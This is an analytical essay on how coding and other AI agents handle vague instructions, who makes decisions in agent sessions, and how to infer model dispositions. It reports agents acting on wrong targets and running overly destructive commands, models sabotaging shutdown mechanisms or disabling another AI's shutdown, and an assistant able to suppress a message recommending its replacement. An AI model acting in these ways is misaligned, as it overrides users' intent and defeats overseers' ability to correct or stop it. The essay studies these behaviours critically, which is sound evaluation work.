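*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests how agents handle vague instructions for routine software operations, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 32 instructions for each of 69 kinds of task, or 2,208 in all. The instructions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. Five combinations of a model and a harness carried out the instructions without having to ask permission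 for each step.

How precisely the instruction specified the target mattered most. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and one run can both hit a wrong target and do too much.

| What the agent did | Target fully named | Vaguest reference |
|---|---|---|
| The intended action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Did more than necessary | 31.4% | 87.0% |

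The vaguest instructions use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects. Agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and acted on it. Sometimes they chose the wrong target, such as a similar object nearby, an object that belonged to someone else or a protected one. They also sometimes did more than the task needed, for example by using a broader or more destructive command, in some cases on the correct target.

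Agents did too much in almost a third of these runs even when the instruction named the target, so vagueness about the target can't be the only cause. The rate of excess action also varied by the kind of system. Across all runs, it was 14.4% for tasks such as closing issues in a project tracker, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two areas, many actions change settings that other services share, so a change meant for one object can easily affect others.

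Agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the configuration, and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. Warning signs in the wording had almost no effect on whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have reached a shared or live system.

### How the harness affects asking

A model's readiness to ask for clarification depends heavily on the harness. Huang and colleagues report how often each combination of model and harness asked, averaged over the six incomplete versions of their tasks.

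| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in almost half of its runs in NullClaw but in 3% of its runs in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked almost twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw.

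The harness accounts for about 46% of the variance in these 20 rates, the model for 12%, and the interaction between them for 41%, using the same method as for models and wordings. Without NullClaw, the model's share rises to 45%, the harness's falls to 5%, and the interaction accounts for the remaining half. The interaction is large either way, so a statement such as "this model asks when it is unsure" needs to specify the harness.

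*Coding Agents Are Guessing* concludes, somewhat differently, that how often an agent asks depends mainly on the model, and that the harness modifies this. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% in OpenCode. But OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The paper suggests that harnesses make a difference because some give the agent an explicit tool for asking the user, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Only two models were run in more than one harness, so the results are also compatible with a large interaction between model and harness.

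A sentence in the system prompt can change how many questions an agent asks. Across 300 runs, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. The model asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would help, without supplying any. Whenever an agent asked a question, they gave that run the agent's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, the share of runs that finished the job within the restrictions would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. The second gain is small mainly because agents asked questions in few of those runs. The estimate is probably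 optimistic, since it assumes that an answer restores everything the agent lacked. When a simulated user did answer, Opus 4.5 still fell well short of its original performance.

### Deleting steps from a supplied plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed steps from a plan and left the goal intact. They studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Its system prompt normally gives the model a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Four models ran with this plan, with no plan, and with six altered versions, including one without the reproduction step and one without the validation step.

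When given no plan, Devstral-small still mostly followed the same four steps. GPT-5 mini followed some of them but often skipped reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, largely went straight from finding the code to patching it. All four models used the same harness, so these differences come from the models.

When the plan left out only reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it in some runs, while the DeepSeek models almost never did. When the plan left out validation, every model except DeepSeek-R1 seems to have still done some. For example, DeepSeek-V3 almost never took steps outside the plan when it was complete, but did so more often when validation was removed, presumably because it was still validating some patches.

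Liu and colleagues conclude that models did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation step, which had helped it catch and correct faulty patches. DeepSeek-R1's success fell the most, but its results are poor evidence about planning because much of the drop came from formatting errors. Without the reproduction step, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 main problems, and these runs ended after repeated errors.

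Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini both wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that step. This suggests that a partial plan can be worse than none because the model treats the list as complete and drops a step it would otherwise have taken. The charity's director could cause the same problem by listing three activities that she meant as examples. The agent might then leave out a check with existing clients that it would have made under her one-line mandate.

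The complete plan sometimes hurt performance too. Each model repaired between 11 and 34 problems without a plan that it failed to repair with the complete plan, though only 4 to 16 after Liu and colleagues allowed for chance. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

A restoration rate therefore depends on how detailed the rest of the instruction is. An agent might restore the newsletter when the director gives only her aim, but not when the evaluator deletes it from a list of ten activities. Evaluators interested in broad mandates should delete the whole list as well as single items.

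### Scoring gaps that have no right answer

Most of these benchmarks compare the agent's choice with one intended answer, so they measure wrong guesses better than choices the instruction leaves open. When "the old one" could mean any of four branches, a score of "wrong target" shows that the agent guessed without asking. To learn the model's preferences, we would need to know which branch it picked and whether it tends to pick the oldest, the largest or the first on the list.

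For a broad mandate, the evaluator can categorize what the agent supplies in place of the deleted information. Suppose the director's full instruction defines reach as households advised per year, and the evaluator deletes that definition. In 20 runs, the agent pursues publicity in 14, advises more households in four and asks what reach means in two. Scoring against the original definition would give a restoration rate of 20% and count the 14 publicity plans as errors. Categorizing the plans shows that this model, in this harness, usually takes "reach" to mean publicity. If the agent had pursued publicity in all 20 runs, that would be semantic collapse, and the deletion would show that the remaining instruction had left the meaning open.

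Clues left in the edited task can make a model seem to supply something that it read. In one AM-Bench task, Huang and colleagues removed the instruction about which data source to use but did not rename a tool for reading "primary data". To check for such leaks, the evaluator can delete an arbitrary detail that nobody could infer, such as a deadline of 14 June. If the agent still plans for 14 June, the date must be somewhere in its files or tools, or the model must have seen the task in training. Liu and colleagues suspect that training explains some repairs in their main benchmark, since models may have learned from published solutions to the same problems.

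When every model restores a deleted goal and no clue explains why, the rest of the instruction may imply that goal, or the models may share a tendency to add it. Comparing their plans with those that experienced charity directors write from the same shortened instruction can help show which explanation is right.

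## Judging from records of real work who made the decisions

To test the effect of deleting part of an instruction, rewording it or changing the model, an evaluator must run the same task many times. Most real work happens once, with a person who answers questions, corrects mistakes and changes her mind. Afterwards, a rater (usually a language model) can read the record of the session, list the decisions and assign each to the person or the agent. This method covers far more work than experiments can, but the record doesn't show what the agent would have done if the person had said something else.

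### What to do, how to do it, and doing it

Suppose the charity's director asks an agent to get the debt-advice leaflets to people who don't read English. The agent picks a translation tool and a page layout, then translates nine leaflets. The director decided what to do and the agent decided how to do it, but measured by the amount of work, almost everything came from the agent.

Some decisions don't fit neatly into these categories. "Start with Polish" is a way of helping people who don't read English, but it also determines who gets help first. The rater needs a written rule for such cases, and the rule affects how much of the plan seems to come from the agent.

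### Who decided what in 400,000 coding sessions

The largest published attempt at this is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that mainly writes and fixes software but also analyses data and drafts documents.

A model read each session and listed all the meaningful decisions. It labelled each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

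Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is a fair description of the averages, although Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions. Planning includes choosing an approach, so some of those decisions were probably about how to build. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of the share of goals that came from Claude.

The figures are averages over sessions, so a short session counts as much as a long one. If the user made both planning decisions in one session and six of 18 in another, the user's average share would be 67%, even though the user made only eight of the 20 decisions, or 40%. Within a session, choosing the product's purpose counts the same as choosing which of two features to build first.

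The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. A person can't make planning decisions once such a session has started, though the initial instruction may be very detailed. The 70% figure may not apply to these sessions.

The attributions are hard to check. Anthropic compared some of the model's other labels with automatic logs and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But a log of code changes can't show whose idea a change was. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though this is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

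### Working independently is different from choosing the goal

Other measures of autonomy track how long an agent works or how often a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such measures and found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer. The later study of 400,000 sessions distinguishes these measures from its own subject, which is who makes the substantive decisions.

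How independently an agent works may not show who chose its goals. An agent that spends six hours translating leaflets from a detailed list works independently, but towards someone else's goals. If the director instead asks "What should we do next?" every five minutes and accepts each answer, the agent supplies every goal even though she intervenes constantly.

In the coding sessions, Claude tended to work more independently when it had more control over planning. It averaged about ten actions per prompt overall, about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

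The results on expertise show why the number of actions is still a poor measure of who made the decisions. A model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. If experts get more work per prompt because they specify more of it, the agent is acting more independently while choosing less of the plan.

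Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that comes to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times in the raw figures. Part of the remaining link also comes from how expertise is rated. The rating model treats precise directions as a sign of expertise, and such directions probably let Claude do more before it has to check back.

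### Autonomy in everyday conversations

In the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) applied a broader measure to conversations from November 2025. Claude answered questions about each anonymised transcript, including how much autonomy the user gave it, the skills involved, and the task's complexity, success and purpose. Judging a whole conversation takes less work than listing its decisions, but the judgement can combine freedom to choose the aim with freedom to choose the method.

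The same report sorts conversations by how the person and Claude worked together. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Their share on the Claude.ai website and apps rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. These figures measure delegation, so a rise would not by itself show that Claude was choosing more of the goals. For example, a request to translate one leaflet into Polish is directive but leaves Claude no choice of goal.

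### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describe the levels that matter most here.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
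|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. People still supervised the work that Claude "led".

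The word "leads" in AL4 could wrongly suggest that Claude sets the direction. At this level, a person supplies a high-level prompt, much like a mandate. The agent presumably chooses many of the subgoals, but the scale doesn't measure how many the prompt had already settled. The AI finds the problem to work on only at AL5. The 26% therefore estimates how much work Claude carries out under broad instructions, and the proportion of research goals that came from Claude could be much higher or lower.

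The rise in the index also depends on where the levels begin. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into AL4. It also depends on how finely the work is divided. "Make the next model better" would probably not count as AL4, but many of the experiments within it might. Epoch AI similarly argues that the tasks listed in O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs, are too broad for tracking the automation of AI research.

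Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A constant bias in the raters would affect the level of the index more than its rise. But if the company changed the rating model between February and August, or if staff began describing Claude's work differently on Slack, the rise could be partly an artefact of that change.

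METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The finding about human control is consistent with people supervising the work at AL4, but METR was measuring speed and did not determine who made individual decisions. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

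*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that don't depend on reading transcripts, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. This share could show machines taking over work from people, but not who chose the aims.

### How a record can mislead

People agree on many things outside the record. Suppose the director and her deputy decide over lunch to focus on the neighbouring town. That afternoon, the agent suggests a Saturday session there and the director types "yes, do that". Someone reading the record would credit the agent with the idea, although the director had already chosen the town and may have been about to suggest the session herself.

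Approving a proposal is also a decision, and its weight depends on how selective the person is. If the director approves half of the agent's proposals, each approval has a surprisal of 1 bit. If she approves 95%, each has only 0.07 bits. A rater who always credits the proposer ignores her selection, while one who always credits the approver gives her full credit in both cases. Surprisal can also underestimate her influence. An agent that has learned what she rejects may stop proposing it, which raises her approval rate even though her preferences shape every proposal.

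Raters may also credit a decision to whoever wrote it down. If the director asks a chatbot for ideas and pastes its answer into the agent, she appears in the record to have made many planning decisions herself. If she hints at what she wants and the agent writes it up as a plan, the agent may get the credit. Xie and colleagues' human-contribution ratio doesn't depend on who wrote the words, but it can give the person too little credit for something she requested and would have got without asking.

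An evaluator can test raters for this error with staged sessions. The evaluator gives each participant a private list of aims, with instructions to state some openly, hint at others and wait for the agent to propose the rest. The evaluator then knows which aims the participants brought and can count how often raters get them right.

A rater that can choose only between the person and the agent will credit the agent with subgoals that came from the harness, the files or chance. If the rater shares the agent's habit of adding a newsletter, it may not list the newsletter as a decision.

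### Combining ratings with reruns

Rerunning a sample of the rated sessions would show how far the attributions can be trusted. The evaluator saves a copy of the files and the conversation just before each subgoal first appears. If the rater credited the subgoal to the person, the evaluator removes her words about it. The agent then continues from that point 20 times, until it would next need a reply. The results might look like this:

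| Subgoal | Rater credits | Reruns that include it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the leaflets into Polish | Director | 2 of 20 | Her request made the difference |
| Start a newsletter | Director | 19 of 20 | The agent would have added it anyway |
| Build a dashboard | Agent | 18 of 20 | The model, the harness or the files reliably produce it |
| Train six volunteers | Agent | 3 of 20 | Chance played a large part |

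The rater credits the director with half of these subgoals, but her words made a clear difference to only one. The rater is still right about the newsletter, because the rating records who expressed an aim, and she did ask for it. The reruns estimate what her request changed. Changing the model or the files in the saved copies could narrow down where the dashboard came from.

A similar comparison may already exist inside Anthropic. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model chose a better next step than the person in research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Counting how often the model chose the same step as the person would instead better show whose decisions the work depended on, because it would identify which of the person's decisions the model would have made without being told.

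Whole sessions are harder to replay than single decisions. Once the agent does something different, the person's recorded replies no longer fit, and simulating new ones would introduce further assumptions. Restarting at each decision avoids this, and the number of restarts would be manageable because a typical Claude Code session had only about four exchanges. Software projects are also easier to restore than most work because their tools usually keep old versions of every file. Replaying the director's newsletter task would require a copy of the mailing list from before the session, and the first newsletter's effect on its recipients couldn't be undone.

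Ratings and reruns can't detect decisions that were made outside the record, such as something a director and her deputy agreed over lunch. To capture these, the evaluator could ask some users to write down, before they start, what they want and what they have already decided. The agent and the rater must not see these notes until the ratings are finished.

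## What the variation shows about a model's dispositions

Suppose one model's plans for the charity mostly aim at publicity, while another's mostly aim at advising more people. The two models clearly respond differently to the director's sentence, but the charity plans alone can't show that the first model has a disposition to favour publicity. A disposition is a stable tendency to pursue certain aims across situations and wordings, so that claim also covers the plans the model would write for a library or a choir.

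### What a claim about dispositions needs

A disposition has to be stable across runs and wordings, but the plans don't have to be identical. For example, a model has a clear leaning toward publicity if it aims for publicity in about 70% of runs under every fair paraphrase of the instruction, while other models do so in 20%.

The tendency also has to recur under unrelated mandates. An evaluator could ask the same model to reduce waste at a food bank, or to prepare a choir for its anniversary. If publicity dominates its plans only when the mandate contains the word "reach", the model has a much narrower tendency to associate that word with publicity.

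A claim about a model's disposition should also hold when the harness changes. DeepSeek V4 Pro's readiness to ask for clarification varied too much between harnesses to meet this standard. A claim that named the harness could still hold, but it would describe a product that combines the model and the harness.

The hardest requirement is to predict new cases correctly. The evaluator writes down a predicted rate before running the agent, then compares that prediction with a simpler one. Suppose models in general begin with publicity in 40% of plans for new organisations, and the claim is that this model will do so in 80%. The claim's score relative to the general rate rises by $\log_2(0.8/0.4) = 1$ bit for each plan that begins with publicity and falls by $\log_2(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.58$ bits for each plan that doesn't. On average, the score rises by 0.48 bits per plan if the model's true rate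 is 80% and falls by 0.55 bits if it is 40%. The break-even point is about 61%, so if the true rate is between 40% and 61%, the claim is right that this model begins with publicity more often than models in general, but it predicts worse than the general rate does.

A model's disposition can depend on conditions, as in "aims at publicity when the mandate doesn't say whom to help". An evaluator can reasonably claim such a disposition if they state the condition in advance, but if they add a condition after every failed prediction, the claim only summarizes past results.

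### Reading the patterns

The table gives an initial interpretation of each pattern of variation across runs, wordings and models. For wordings and models, "high" means clearly more variation than repeated runs alone would produce.

| Runs | Wordings | Models | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | A tendency specific to a model | Unrelated mandates and another harness |
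| Low | Low | Low | A required subgoal, a tendency that all the models share, or an effect of the harness or files | Plans by people, and plans with the subgoal forbidden |
| Low | High | Low | Wordings that differ in content, or a phrase that all the models read alike | Whether independent readers accept the same plans under each wording |
| Low | High | High | Models that respond differently to phrasing | Each model's rate under each wording |
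| High | Low | Low | No settled preference | Whether broader codes show a common aim |
| High | Low | High | Different leanings, none of them settled | Each model's rate, with more runs |
| High | High | Low or high | No settled preference, with odds that depend on phrasing | More wordings, then more runs |

The second row is the most likely to mislead, because a newsletter that every model always adds looks just like one that the mandate requires. Unrelated mandates can help distinguish the two, because a habit should carry over to tasks that don't require it. No workable plan for cutting the charity's electricity bill needs a newsletter, so if the models add one there too, either they share a tendency or something in the harness leads them to it.

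High variation across runs can also hide a preference if the codes are too narrow. Even a rare choice can be a disposition worth knowing about. For example, a model that spends the reserve fund in 5% of runs, whatever the charity, has no settled preference for doing so, but the charity's director would want to know.

### Was the agent protecting itself or confused?

The best-known dispute about inferring a model's aims from its behaviour concerns shutdown. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. This could mean that they have a drive to preserve themselves, or that they had received two conflicting instructions and guessed wrongly which one mattered more.

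In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the second reading on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. In the first four versions, the agent counted as compliant only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem. Submitting its answers early or looking at the shutdown script counted as a failure.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
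| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning of deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked in all 500 runs of OpenAI's o3 and all 500 of o4-mini. With no resistance in those 1,000 runs, the formula for identical runs puts the rate of resistance below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for that wording and environment.

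The last two rows are the main evidence for ambiguity. A drive for self-preservation should be strongest when the model faces deletion, and it should not disappear because the maths is done. The model's written reasoning also supports this explanation. When the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote about finishing its task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the environment is too sensitive to wording to reveal any mild preference for survival, and that the results suggest accidents caused by unclear instructions.

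Palisade's evidence is harder to explain by ambiguity alone. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Palisade told models in one prompt that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Stricter prompts mostly lowered resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind did not test Grok, so its perfect scores don't explain that result. When it tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the prompts it had written. Google DeepMind reasonably takes this as more evidence of sensitivity to wording, but it also means that compliance is no more stable across clear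 wordings than resistance is.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post makes the best argument against it. Staying switched on is an *instrumentally convergent* subgoal, meaning that it helps with almost any goal an agent might have. A model may pursue it for that reason and still obey an explicit order, so its obedience doesn't show that the reasoning was absent. Nobody can write an order against every unwanted subgoal of this kind. One of the investigators replied that there is a narrow version of this reasoning, in which the model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task it was just given, and a general version, in which training has made the model protect itself whatever it is doing. The investigator thinks the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following explain everything the investigators saw. The commenter answered that the narrow version was already the concern, because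 a more capable model would apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened and disagree about which disposition it reveals. The experiments support the view that the model tries to finish its task unless clearly instructed otherwise, and give little support to the view that it tries to survive. But trying to finish a task, though narrower, is still a disposition, and it could make the model resist under many unrelated mandates. The last row of the table doesn't help distinguish the two views, because an agent with no unfinished task has no reason to resist on either one. A better test would train an aim into the model and then threaten that aim, with no conflicting instruction in the prompt.

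The dispute has continued with newer models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fall to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The article contrasts this with work at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, where the prompts contained no such language and Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI in 99.7% of trials. The two AIs had a history of friendly interaction. Removing goal-stressing language rules out one cause of the behaviour, but a history of friendship is also a strong cue about how the scenario should continue.

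### Changing the incentives and the instructions

Arguments about a single scenario tend to go unresolved, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied many scenarios at once in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 11 environments in which an agent could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. They tested 23 models from 2025 or earlier and collected 628,653 samples.

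Twelve features of the situation varied at random from sample to sample. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. These included whether the system prompt gave the agent a goal, whether the people in the scenario had conflicting aims, and whether the agent faced replacement. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, and incidental details such as the date.

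Järviniemi and colleagues compare rates of bad behaviour under different conditions because a single rate has too many explanations. If a model suppresses the message in 10% of runs, it may be protecting itself, or the researchers may have found a scenario that would push a model into almost anything. If the rate falls when the message no longer threatens the assistant, self-protection becomes more plausible. They estimated all twelve effects together with a logistic regression:

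$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of feature $i$. Effects on this scale are ratios of odds. Doubling the odds takes a rate of 5% to about 10%, and a rate of 50% to 67%.

To divide the credit, they measured how much the fit improved with only the strategic features ($S$), with only the others ($N$), and with all twelve ($T$). Their formula is equivalent to

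$$\text{strategic share} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S}{T} + \frac{T-N}{T}\right),$$

the average of what the strategic features explain by themselves and what they add once the others are already in. If $S$ is 60, $N$ is 50 and $T$ is 100, the share is 55%.

The measured share was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. According to AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving the agent a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When these two features had a clear effect in a given model and environment, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. A claim about dispositions needs that consistency across models and settings. But telling the agent not to do things people would disapprove of, or to consult them when unsure, mattered about as much. The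 measured share also depends on which twelve features the researchers chose, as AISI acknowledges.

Even the strategic half does not measure the models' own aims. One of its two most influential features is a goal written in the system prompt, so an agent that acts on it is pursuing an aim supplied by the harness. Whether the unsanctioned action would work also made little difference, though it should matter to agents that choose actions for their results. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences, but they had described the action's effectiveness less explicitly than the conflicts and threats.

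The transcripts also contain an example of an innocent explanation. In an environment about buying computer chips, the newest Claude models almost never disobeyed when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often failed to send an urgent email the user had asked for. In many of these failures, the model asked the user for clarification first, which is arguably sensible when the stakes are higher.

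The paper says that it gives no direct evidence on deeper questions such as whether models are genuinely misaligned. This more cautious reading is better than that of AISI's summary, which says that earlier one-off examples are "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". Early versions of the environments typically produced no bad behaviour, so the researchers had to adjust them to get any, and some models said that they were in a test.

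Adjusting a test until a rare subgoal appears can mislead an evaluator about what caused it. An evaluator might reword a charity mandate forty times until an agent spends the reserve fund, then remove the word "urgent" and see the spending stop. The word may have had no effect, because a result selected for being unusual tends to disappear whatever is changed next. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying out their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. An evaluator of mandates could similarly develop the wording on one set of runs and test the effect of "urgent" on a fresh set.

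### Willingness and ability

An aim can also be missing from a plan because the agent is bad at pursuing it. If a model never opens the Saturday session, it may care little about in-person advice, or it may be unable to work the library's booking system. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a way to distinguish these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

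$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{result of random choices}},$$

using average results. A weak model can score 1 by doing its best, and a strong one can score well below 1 by not bothering.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights that accurately and picked the two blocks with the highest estimates. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulation gives 18 cm and the model's real towers average 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 2/3.

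Most of the models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks, mainly because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, but left them well below what its abilities allowed. The consistent ranking and the limited effect of rewording make the tendency to fall short a decent candidate for a disposition, though all the tasks used blocks and the models date from early 2025 or before.

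The score measures only commitment to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, aims that compete with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean a weak commitment to the stated goal or a strong commitment to an unstated one. The charity should also test ability separately. If an agent opens the Saturday session without trouble when the director asks for it, lack of ability doesn't explain why the agent left the session out of its plan.

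### A key that opens nothing

An agent going out of its way for something useless is a more direct sign of an unstated aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B on reaching a goal square in grids of walls and open squares. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent needed a key. It succeeded every time, so it could handle a required subgoal.

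The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. An agent unaffected by the key would collect it about half the time at most, but this one collected it in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% on the same grids without the key, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

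Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in video games. If so, collecting the key is like adding the newsletter, on a smaller scale. Both are subgoals that make sense in most of a model's training texts, and the model adds them even where the task doesn't call for them. The test works because it is clear what the grid task requires. Evaluators could put similar decoys in broader tasks. For example, they could ask a model only to cut a charity's heating bill, and leave an unused mailing-list account in the charity's folder.

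To find out why the agent made inefficient moves in ordinary grids, the researchers also examined its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from these activations. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. The researchers then checked each of the agent's moves against the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than from some other aim.

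The figure should be read with some caution. When several routes are equally short, two of the four possible moves are often correct, so some wrong moves will count as correct on even a poor map by chance. Across all moves, about 87% of the agent's choices fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed one. The probe also had no label for keys, so it could not explain why the agent was drawn to them. Altering the activations at a single layer of the network did not change the agent's choices. The researchers had to alter every layer at once to change them, which leaves open whether the agent uses the map that the probe found.

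Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model lists of two to four steps to program, and found 122 attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier text) whose output encodes the next step. They copied this output from a Python run, three tokens before the code for that step began, into a C++ run. The model then wrote the operation from the Python run in C++ about 87% of the time. The encoding therefore captures what the code is for separately from how it is written, a distinction that people who label plans by hand also try to draw. However, the prompts stated every step. The method would be more informative about dispositions if it could detect a step that the model was about to add unasked, such as a newsletter.

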